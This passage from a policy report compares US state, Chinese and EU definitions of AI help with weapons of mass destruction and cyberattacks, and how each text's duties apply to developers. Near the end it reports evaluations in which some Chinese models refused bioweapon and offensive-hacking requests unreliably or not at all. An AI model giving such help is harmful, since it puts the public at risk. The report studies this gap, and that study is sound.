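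From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The statute does not require it to review "expert-level assistance" or the number 50.

### The same words in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a bill closer to a prohibition. The 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)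 Act*, drops the ban on deployment and repeats California's weapons clause and its three exclusions word for word.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it "virtually identical" to the other two. The three laws differ mainly in what they require of the companies they cover. The Illinois details below come from the bill before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

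| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties in 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Exemption for university research | No | Yes, for accredited institutions in the state | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

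New York's exemption for universities will rarely matter, since few could afford 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois audit is a larger change. An auditor with no financial interest in the developer must have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements. But the auditor checks the company against the company's own framework, and the bill does not require the auditor to judge whether the company set a sensible CBRN threshold.

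### Criminal law and the intent of the teacher

Congress restricted weapons instruction long before chatbots existed. Since 1999, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code has made it a crime to teach someone how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information on how to do so, if the teacher or distributor intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A chemistry lecturer who explains to a full hall how to make nerve agents commits no crime under this section, but she probably does if she gives the same explanation to a student who has told her that he plans to attack a federal courthouse.

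The federal criminal definition of "weapon of mass destruction" covers more weapons than the AI laws do. It includes ordinary bombs and grenades as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so a pipe bomb counts, and it sets no minimum number of victims. Other sections of federal criminal law make it a crime to develop or possess biological or chemical weapons, and the section on chemical weapons also forbids assisting "in any way".

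Courts have read such broad words narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under the chemical weapons statute for spreading irritant chemicals on her rival's door knob, car and mailbox, which left the rival with a minor thumb burn. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover her conduct. SB 53 does not define a chemical weapon, and a California court might well read the term in the same common-sense way.

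Criminal law focuses on intent because the same information can be harmless or lethal depending on who passes it to whom. The First Amendment also generally prevents the government from punishing people for publishing true information just because a reader might misuse it. Requiring intent or knowledge allows the law to punish an accomplice without also punishing someone who writes a textbook.

A test based on intent works badly for AI, because a model has no intent that a court would recognise and its developer usually knows nothing about the person asking. A user in Denver who types that he wants to infect people may be committing a crime, but to convict the company, a prosecutor would have to show that it knew of his plan. It is doubtful that software processing his sentence counts as the company knowing. The state laws avoid this problem by using definitions based on what the model can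 do, which a company can test before release and without a suspect. But capability alone is weak evidence of blame, since the same knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. That is a good reason for the state laws to penalise companies for missing documents and broken promises, and for prison to remain the penalty for people who intend harm.

### The government as a customer

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who may set limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can cause a firm to lose government business, and Anthropic went to court. In July the Los Angeles Times opinion column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) portrayed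 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as still angry about the dispute.

The dispute shows that the administration will not let a supplier's policy restrict the government's lawful use of weapons. It was not about weapons assistance to the public, and nothing in it suggests that the government wants chatbots to help terrorists. Officials can argue that elected leaders and the law should decide what the armed forces do, and that a contractor with a veto would be accountable to nobody. Anthropic can answer that any company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, especially when there is little law on that purpose. State law does not help the company, because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A limit on the Pentagon therefore has to come from federal law or from a contract that the Pentagon is willing to sign.

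### Whether Congress will override the states

A federal statute can override state law (pre-emption), but an executive order cannot do so unless a statute authorizes it. By the end of November 2026, the federal attempts to displace state AI laws consisted of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Congress had passed no pre-emption statute, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

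The White House has had more success with informal pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that a Republican bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold was "unfixable", and that the bill died there.

The most important proposal for the weapons definition is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main duties in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise those laws. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a different version, which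 would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in place.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto on their own, and the state definitions remain in effect for now.

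### Narrow rules, written by a few states

The best argument for the American approach is that it places heavy duties on very few companies. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law reaches perhaps a dozen, and calls the conduct the law lists "unlikely to be controversial". Start-ups and most university laboratories have no duties. The definition is also hard to extend to other conduct. A later government could use a vaguer ban on dangerous knowledge to press companies to suppress research or political speech, but it would struggle to present either as expert-level help with a weapon that could kill dozens of people. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, so it is reasonable to make companies disclose their methods before the law prescribes one.

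That last argument weakens with time. Disclosure is useful if someone competent reads the documents and can act on them, but SB 53 gives California's officials no power to reject a framework. If the published frameworks are poor, the legislature will have to set its own standard.

Another objection is that California, New York and Illinois, home to about a fifth of Americans, can in effect set rules for the whole country, because developers tend to train one model for all of it. When Newsom signed SB 53, he was open about wanting influence outside California, writing of AI policies "beyond our borders". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, wants one national standard and warns that states could define AI products differently. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill, defends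 state experiments, but he too would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

Schruers's warning is weak when applied to the weapons definition, because the three states copied the same words. A company must track different deadlines and, in Illinois, hire an auditor, but it can assess its model once for all three. The complaint about representation is stronger, since voters in the other 47 states had no say. But Congress represents those voters and can replace the state laws whenever it agrees on a text. Striking the laws down without a replacement would leave those voters with no public definition of CBRN assistance that binds a developer. The company, not California, still decides what the user in Denver may learn.

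## How China defines weapons misuse by AI

The Chinese text that deals most directly with AI help with weapons is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance that no official can fine a company merely for ignoring. A standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), published the first edition in September 2024 and has issued a new one each September since. China also has binding rules on AI, but these grew mainly out of the government's wish to control political content. A company has to read the framework and the binding rules together to know what China expects of it on weapons.

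### A standards committee under the internet regulator

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which manages national standards, but it works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the framework's annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. Research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, also contributed to the 2025 edition, according to its acknowledgements.

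TC260 writes standards, but the framework is not one of them. Chinese national standards carry the prefix GB if mandatory and GB/T if recommended, and the framework has neither. TC260 described the first edition as "essential technical guidance", according to China Daily (2024). Lin (2025) called the second a "guideline" in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily. No legislature voted on either edition. The first edition contains no penalties, and most of its instructions use the word "should". It addresses many more people than the EU code or California's SB 53, with separate advice for developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government, and the general public.

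Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but they expect, with some evidence, that China will turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first edition, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry out the framework. Several of those standards, which cover labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

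### The weapons entry in Framework 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers weapons in item 3.2.2(c), under the heading "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". The item describes serious risks to national, economic and public health security and gives two examples. One is "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The other is designing cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.

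Both examples follow President Biden's 2023 order closely, but TC260 drops radiological weapons from the list and adds missiles. The heading's term "dual-use items" comes from export control, and China's older export regulations dealt with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology, which may explain the difference. The omission may matter little in practice, because the words "such as" make the list illustrative, and a bomb that scattered radioactive material over a city would plainly threaten public health. But if a company turned the item into a checklist for its testers, the checklist would not mention radiological weapons.

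A test about non-experts does not suit missiles well, because the people most likely to build one with a model's help are engineers working for a government or a well-funded armed group. The example does not cover these engineers, so they would come under the item only through its general wording on national security.

The phrase "greatly reducing" sets a threshold for uplift but gives no number. It refers to the skill a task demands, whereas human uplift studies usually measure how often people succeed. The item also sets no minimum for casualties or damage.

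Cruder weapons come under item 3.2.2(b), on crime. It covers the use of AI in illegal activities related to terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs, including teaching criminal techniques, hiding illegal acts and making tools for them. The item does not require great uplift or great harm, so a lesson in building a pipe bomb for an attack would count even if the user could have found it in a library. The same lesson would not count if it were for a licensed demolition firm, because the item depends on a crime. The framework therefore contains two approaches that American law keeps in separate statutes, one based on what a model can do and one based on what the user is doing.

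### Filtering data and tracing use

Framework 1.0 proposes three measures that bear directly on weapons. Developers should select training data strictly to exclude "sensitive data in high-risk fields" such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles (4.1.2(c)). Companies should limit their services to what users need and remove features that people might abuse (4.2.2(a)). They should also improve their tracing of the end use of their systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction (4.2.2(b)).

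TC260 does not define "sensitive data", which could mean only classified documents or could also include published papers on how a virus spreads. A table at the end of the framework lists the data exclusion as a countermeasure to improper training content and data leakage, but not to the misuse of dual-use technology. The committee may therefore have intended the exclusion at least partly to keep models from revealing secrets. A developer concerned only with secrecy could leave every published virology paper in the training data, including those that would help a terrorist.

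Filtering training data also differs from the control in the EU code, which requires the developer to find out what the finished model can do. In the earlier example of a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 6 per cent, removing documents about weapons before training might lower the 6 to 2. It might also change almost nothing, because the model has learned the same biology from textbooks and can work out the rest. Only a test of the finished model would show which had happened, and a developer could comply fully with 4.1.2(c) without running one. The framework does advise developers to test their models regularly and write detailed reports, but that advice does not mention weapons or make release depend on the results.

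The filter's one considerable advantage is with open-weight models, which Chinese developers have increasingly promoted, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story. Limits on features and tracing of use stop working once someone has downloaded such a model, but a model that never learned a technique still lacks that knowledge after a user has trained away its refusals. The user can supply the missing documents, but must first find them and understand which ones matter.

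If a developer leaves knowledge out of the training data, the model can't provide it to anyone, including a verified vaccine researcher who could be exempted from a refusal rule. A broad filter would also remove much of the science that makes a model useful in medicine.

Tracing end use, by contrast, leaves the model's knowledge intact and looks for the person who misuses it. It follows the logic of export control, in which a state licenses a pump or a chemical and then checks where it went. Tracing suits a contract with a known laboratory better than a public chatbot, because a company can inspect a laboratory but sees only a few lines of text from most of its users. It also starts after release, when a dangerous answer may already have reached someone. Under the framework, service providers should also reserve the right to end a service early if they detect misuse.

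### "Loss of control" in the 2025 edition

Framework 2.0 (September 2025) renamed the weapons risk as the loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Loss of control here means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond the states and institutions that guard it, although elsewhere in the document the term refers to AI escaping human command.

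According to the explanation, quoted at length in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), developers often train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. Extremists or terrorists could exploit these capabilities to obtain know-how and even to design, manufacture, synthesise and use weapons, "undermining existing control regimes" and increasing security risks in all regions.

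Retrieval weakens the case for relying on a data filter, because a model connected to a search tool may fetch and explain a protocol that the company removed from its training data. TC260 nevertheless kept the data exclusion among its countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer regard the passage as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that the training of a modern model inevitably includes dual-use knowledge. They describe the risk as CBRN misuse, although the wording they quote still names missiles and omits radiological weapons.

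The 2025 passage also describes different people. The 2024 edition described non-experts, whatever their motives, while the 2025 passage describes extremists and terrorists, who may have any level of skill. A trained microbiologist who joins a terrorist group therefore fits only the new description, though a curious student who grows something dangerous by accident fits the old one better.

The reference to control regimes adds a kind of harm that the EU and US state definitions do not mention. Treaties and export controls work partly because weapons know-how is scarce and hard to pass on. If a model made that knowledge common, inspectors and customs officers would have a harder job, which a government could count as a harm even before anyone had built a weapon.

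The 2025 edition acknowledges that open-weight models will make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". In response, it proposes stronger assessment of security flaws that spread from base models to the products built on them. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and they are right, because a model that explains nerve agents well has no security flaw in the usual sense.

Framework 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on where the system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. These factors suit AI in a hospital or a power grid, where the setting determines much of the danger. They are harder to apply to a general chatbot, because perhaps only one user in a million may be working on a weapon.

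### The 2026 edition and other recent guidance

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with the shift from systems that answer questions to systems that carry out tasks. The preface describes larger-scale automated cyberattacks, online dangers that spread into the physical world, and models that may improve themselves faster than people can foresee. A new appendix covers AI agents, and the edition calls for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. The committee says it updated its classification of risks, so the 2024 and 2025 wording may not be its latest position on weapons.

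Other recent guidance is no more binding. TC260's secretariat publishes a series of practice guides. One of them, the draft *网络安全标准实践指南* (TC260, 2026) on the safe use of AI, describes the series as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical advice. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, led a set of safety commitments by companies. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025) reports that the commitments added preventing frontier AI risks to an industry pledge from the previous year, and that the institute planned to follow them up through disclosure and testing.

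*非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a collection from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, examines how terrorist groups and international criminal gangs might misuse advanced models. One chapter covers terrorists' use of highly capable language models, and another covers what governments can do at home.

### Binding rules that bear on weapons

The main binding text for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must not generate content that endangers national security, content that promotes terrorism, extremism or violence, or other content that laws and administrative regulations forbid. Instructions for making a nerve agent do not, on their own, obviously promote terrorism, extremism or violence,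 so a regulator would probably have to rely on the national security ban or the ban on other illegal content.

The measures also require a provider that finds a user engaged in illegal activity to warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service, keep records, and report to the authorities. If the person in Chengdu asks a Chinese chatbot how to grow a pathogen in order to infect others, the company may therefore have to refuse and also report the conversation, which the EU code does not require.

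TC260 turned the measures into a set of tests in 2024, in a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. In the document's general remarks, TC260 asked providers to pay attention to the possibility that people might use AI to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for this. For other subjects, a provider must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those in the test. These questions cover discriminatory content and content that violates "core socialist values", a category that includes the promotion of terrorism and violence. A 95 per cent pass mark makes sense for political embarrassments because a government can tolerate a few, but it would be far too low for weapons requests, where it could allow five usable protocols in every hundred.

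A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The standard is only recommended, but a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has good reason to follow it, because many such services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to support research, develop ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. The article gives officials a basis for further rules but does not itself specify what a developer must test. An older provision of the law forbids anyone to publish information online about making prohibited or controlled items, and China's criminal code makes it a crime to teach criminal methods. Like the American law on weapons instruction, these two provisions apply more easily to a person who posts or teaches something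 than to a company whose software produces an answer that no employee has read.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technology, services and technical data as well as goods. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows or should know that the item may help someone abroad develop or use weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or may be used for terrorism. The "should know" standard is demanding, and a prosecutor might argue that a user's questions gave the company reason to know of the risk. It is unclear whether a model's automatic answer counts as an export. Framework 1.0 only reminds companies that supply models abroad to comply with export controls.

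China is preparing more binding rules. In May 2026, officials issued a policy on AI agents that requires developers to be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour. The Standard reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. A Foreign Ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The agent standard could apply to weapons misuse if it covered agents that order ingredients or run laboratory equipment, but its reported purpose is to keep agents under human control.

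### The case for development and security together

Chinese officials defend their approach as giving equal weight to development and security. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the first priority and the prevention of risk both the starting point and the goal, which leaves open what happens when they conflict. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from 中国信息通信研究院, the institute that led the company commitments, makes the argument in economic terms. It likens AI's growth to a flywheel in which wider use and innovation drive each other, and argues that the industry can grow sustainably only if developers build safety into it.

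A country that wants AI in its schools, factories and hospitals has little reason to prohibit a capable model just because it can answer chemistry questions. If developers could prevent misuse by removing the most dangerous documents from the training data and watching for suspicious use, the rest of the model would remain available to everyone. China's many open-weight developers would also find it easier to filter their data than to run a human uplift study, which requires volunteers and laboratory time. These advantages support filtering as a minimum, but they don't justify skipping uplift studies at companies that can afford them.

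The state has a larger role in this scheme than in SB 53. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, the 2026 framework assigns rules, standards and monitoring to government departments. Companies must build safety into every step from design to a product's withdrawal. China takes a similar position on international governance. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says that no country or company can find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should have the main role.

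Annual revision is another practical advantage. TC260 added retrieval tools to its account of the weapons risk within a year, without waiting for a legislature. But companies cannot plan around a text that changes every September as easily as they can around a statute.

### Soft force and missing numbers

A company can ignore the weapons entry without breaking any law. TC260 cannot fine anyone, whereas California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. The usual reply to this objection is that guidance in China soon develops into standards and rules. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary on the 2026 edition, describes a clear path from framework to national standard, then to rules for each industry, and finally to how companies grade their own risks.

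The labelling standards followed that path, but they are an easy case because officials can see whether a video has a label, and labels help the government control information, which it already wanted to do. Testing a model for weapons knowledge is harder. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, told Chinese state media in September 2026 that three related kinds of testing urgently needed to improve: routine professional testing of safety guardrails, tests for contaminated training data, and tests for backdoors in open-source components. His remarks suggest that a binding weapons standard would at first be difficult to enforce.

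A related complaint is that Framework 1.0 calls for registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" without giving a number. The EU and California both give a figure for training computation, so a developer can at least work out whether their rules apply. Chinese researchers have made a broader version of this criticism. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, 贾, 张 and colleagues (2025) find existing schemes for classifying language-model risks fragmented and propose scoring real incidents and sorting risks into high, medium and low.

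Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write the 2026 framework, defends flexibility in the same China National Radio report. He wants the content and scope of tests to change with the technology, and describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This is sensible, but inspectors need a standard to check against, and "greatly reducing" the skill required is too vague to be one. The word "significantly" in the EU code has the same weakness.

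### Weapons and ideological security in one document

Item 3.2.1(a) of Framework 1.0, a few pages before the entry on weapons, lists threats to "ideological security" among the dangers of AI-generated content. In China, "ideological security" means protecting the Communist Party's ideas and authority. Because the same document covers both subjects, critics can reasonably question whether the state will keep its efforts to prevent weapons misuse separate from its efforts to protect the Party.

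Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on six risks of AI. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he began with hostile forces that use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten political, institutional and ideological security, then turned to cyberattacks. None of the six risks, as HK01 reports them, concerned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Chen would naturally stress subversion because he is responsible for catching spies, so his list does not show how the whole government ranks these risks.

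Chinese defenders of the framework reply that its scope has widened. Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that the 2025 edition goes beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content to cover social structures and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, says the edition brought extreme risks into policy, including the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. He also says the framework is moving closer to international practice, though his examples concern labelling and tracing AI-generated content.

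These replies show that the concern about weapons is more than a cover for censorship. A reader can also accept item 3.2.2(c) and reject item 3.2.1(a), since neither depends on the other. The methods are harder to separate. A system that identifies users and traces what they do with a model could help the police find someone planning a gas attack or someone writing about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. The important safeguard is a court or an independent body that can limit the second use, and the framework provides for neither.

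The objection about democratic consent is more serious, because China's voters cannot remove the government that the CAC serves, while European voters can replace the parliament behind the AI Act. The Chinese government rejects this comparison and calls its system a "whole-process people's democracy", in which officials consult the public throughout rather than only at elections. TC260 did consult many institutes and companies. But a Chinese citizen who thought the training-data rule too strict for medicine, or too lax for safety, could complain to the CAC but could not vote for a party that promised to change it. The lack of elections does not make the weapons entry wrong, and almost any elected parliament would probably have accepted most of it. It matters more for the vague parts, such as which data are "sensitive" and whose use should be traced, because the public has to trust officials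 it did not choose to decide them.

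## How much the differences matter in practice

The EU, American and Chinese texts are most similar on the danger of a model that lets an amateur build a weapon of mass destruction. President Biden's order described this danger in October 2023, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024, and the EU code in July 2025.

| | US order (2023, since revoked) | China's Framework 1.0 (2024) | EU code (2025) |
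|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "greatly reducing the capability requirements" | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" |
| Who gains | "non-experts" | "non-experts" | "malicious actors" |
| Acts | design, synthesise, acquire, use | design, synthesise, acquire, use | design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, use |
| Weapons | CBRN | nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles | CBRN weapons or materials |

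The American and Chinese texts list the same four acts in the same order, and the English version of the Chinese text comes from TC260 itself. As examples of cyber misuse, both describe automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of potential targets. The EU code includes "automated vulnerability discovery".

The similar wording doesn't prove that anyone copied. TC260 gives no source for the passage. Its translators may have used American phrasing for a sentence that Chinese officials wrote independently, or both governments may have drawn on the same research. The EU's drafters write in the European Commission's safety chapter that their list of risks takes "international approaches" into account, but they don't name any. Researchers in China and the United States also seem to worry about similar things. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark,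 describes a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory study of about 20 Chinese and Western models, with findings similar to those of Western laboratories.

Because the definitions are similar, a developer can use one experiment to assess a model under several governments' rules. If a human uplift study finds that novices' chance of success rises from 1 to 6 per cent, the developer can use that result to judge whether the change is "significant" under the EU code and whether the skill required has fallen "greatly" under the Chinese framework. California's SB 53 requires more evidence, because it refers to "expert-level assistance" and sets a minimum for harm.

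### Seven requests under three definitions

The texts differ more on requests that don't involve chemical or biological weapons. The table applies them to seven requests to a model large enough to fall under both the EU and the Californian rules. "Yes" means that the developer must, or in China should, treat such help as part of a risk it manages, not that the model must refuse.

| Request | EU code | California's SB 53 | China's Framework 1.0 |
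|---|---|---|---|
| Help making a nerve agent | Yes, if it significantly lowers barriers or increases the impact | Yes, if the help is expert-level and could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Yes, if it greatly reduces the skill a non-expert needs |
| Help building a radiological device | Yes, on the same test | Yes, on the same test | Not by name, but the general wording on security and public health fits |
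| Help with missile guidance | Not by name; the company decides whether it is a further risk | No, unless it counts as help releasing a CBRN weapon | Yes, by name |
| Help with a cyberattack on a power grid | Yes, as cyber offence | Only if the model attacks without meaningful human oversight and the harm is large enough | Yes, as a cyber weapon or a cyberattack |
| Help making a conventional bomb | Probably not | No | Yes, if the purpose is criminal |
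| A summary of public sources on a chemical weapon | Yes, if the summary itself makes a significant difference | No, if a source other than an AI model offers substantially similar information | No exclusion for public information |
| A question from a government laboratory | No exemption for a general-purpose model, though the laboratory is hardly a "malicious actor" | No, if the work is lawful federal activity; other governments get no exclusion | No exemption, but the item concerns "improper use or abuse" |

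The texts differ most clearly on missile guidance. SB 53 does not cover helping an engineer steer a missile with a conventional warhead, while TC260 names missiles alongside nuclear weapons. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits help with targeting software, so on this point it goes further than the law of the company's home state.

A radiological device, which scatters radioactive material, might kill few people and still leave a business district unusable for years. California's SB 53 has separate thresholds for casualties and property damage, and it defines property as "tangible or intangible", so the device could pass the $1 billion property threshold with far fewer than 50 casualties. A court would have to decide how much of the clean-up bill and lost rent counts as property damage.

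The Chinese framework is the widest on the power grid. TC260's item on cyberattacks includes cracking passwords and sending phishing emails, whereas the EU entry concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The Chinese framework also warns that staff of government agencies may leak secrets by typing internal data into a model, so the government laboratory scientist's question could be dangerous even if the answer is harmless.

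A company that wanted one rule for all three markets could treat every "yes" in the table as a "yes" everywhere. This would do little harm in the case of missiles, since relatively few people have an innocent need for a guidance system. It would do more harm in the case of summaries of public sources, because California's exclusion helps teachers and journalists as well as developers.

### A mid-sized model and a mid-sized attack

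Whether some of these rules apply depends on how much computation it took to train the model. By the rule of thumb *C ≈ 6ND*, training a model with 250 billion parameters (*N*) on 20 trillion tokens (*D*) takes 6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 30 per cent of California's 10²⁶.

Under the AI Act, the developer must assess whether the model could help with CBRN weapons, unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. SB 53 imposes no duties on the developer for this model unless it adds more than 7 × 10²⁵ operations of later training, over twice the amount in the original run. China's framework advises developers of any size. In the opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), California's legislators concede that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic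 risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

If the developer sells this model in both Europe and the United States, the user in Denver probably benefits from any safeguards it adds to satisfy the EU, because the developer has little reason to maintain a less safe American version. But she may not be able to read the framework and risk summaries that SB 53 would have required the developer to publish.

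Suppose someone uses a larger model, which all the texts cover, in a chemical attack that seriously injures 40 people and does $200 million in damage. That is 80 per cent of California's casualty threshold and 20 per cent of its damage threshold, and the statute does not allow the two to be added. On the simplest reading, the developer need not report the attack to California.

The duty to report covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". California's attorney general could also argue that such a risk materialised even with fewer than 51 victims, because hundreds of people might have breathed the gas if the wind had not changed. The argument is plausible, but it would make the duty depend on an estimate of what might have happened.

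The EU code gives the developer 15 days to report serious harm to people's health that involves its model, even if there are few victims. The Chinese framework's item on crime would cover a model that taught the attacker how to carry out the attack, even if nobody had been hurt. For this attack, then, the choice of text matters a good deal for what officials learn afterwards, but less for what the developer should have done beforehand, since nobody could have known during testing that 40 people would be injured.

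### Whose safety each text counts

Suppose instead that a model gives expert-level help with a nerve-agent attack in Nairobi that seriously injures 60 people, none of them American, European or Chinese. California's definition refers to "people" and does not limit where they live or where the attack happens, so on its plain words all 60 count. But the definition excludes lawful federal activity, so people whom the US government lawfully harms with a model's help do not count, wherever they are.

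The EU definition requires a "significant impact on the Union market", a condition that Appendix 1.2.1 of the code repeats from the AI Act. Because that impact can come from the model's reach, a model with many European users might meet the condition even if the worst harm occurs in Kenya. On a stricter reading, the harm itself would have to affect Europe. A contagious pathogen would probably spread that far, but a nerve agent stays close to the point of release. A company that signed the code must examine CBRN risk on either reading, though it could argue that only effects on the Union count in judging how serious the risk is.

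China's item on weapons refers to "national security, economic security, and public health security" without specifying which country's. One of the framework's principles is to "safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests", which suggests that China's own security comes first. But another principle is that AI should benefit humanity, and the framework lists interference in other countries' affairs among the dangers of AI. The 2025 edition's concern about security in all regions also makes it easier to include the victims in Nairobi.

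These differences probably have little effect on testing before release, because a model that can guide a novice in Lyon can usually guide one in Nairobi, and the tester does not need to know where the attack would take place. The differences matter more for incident reports, for judgments of severity, and for any government's moral claim to set rules for people whose safety its definition leaves out.

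### What refusal tests have found

Several reports suggest that Chinese models refuse less often. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rejected requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. The article gives neither refusal rates nor the test's design, so it is evidence of the direction of the gap but not its size. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and that the model refused none of them. Dual-use tasks can have legitimate purposes, however, so a model that accepts all of them might still refuse an explicit request for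 help with a weapon.

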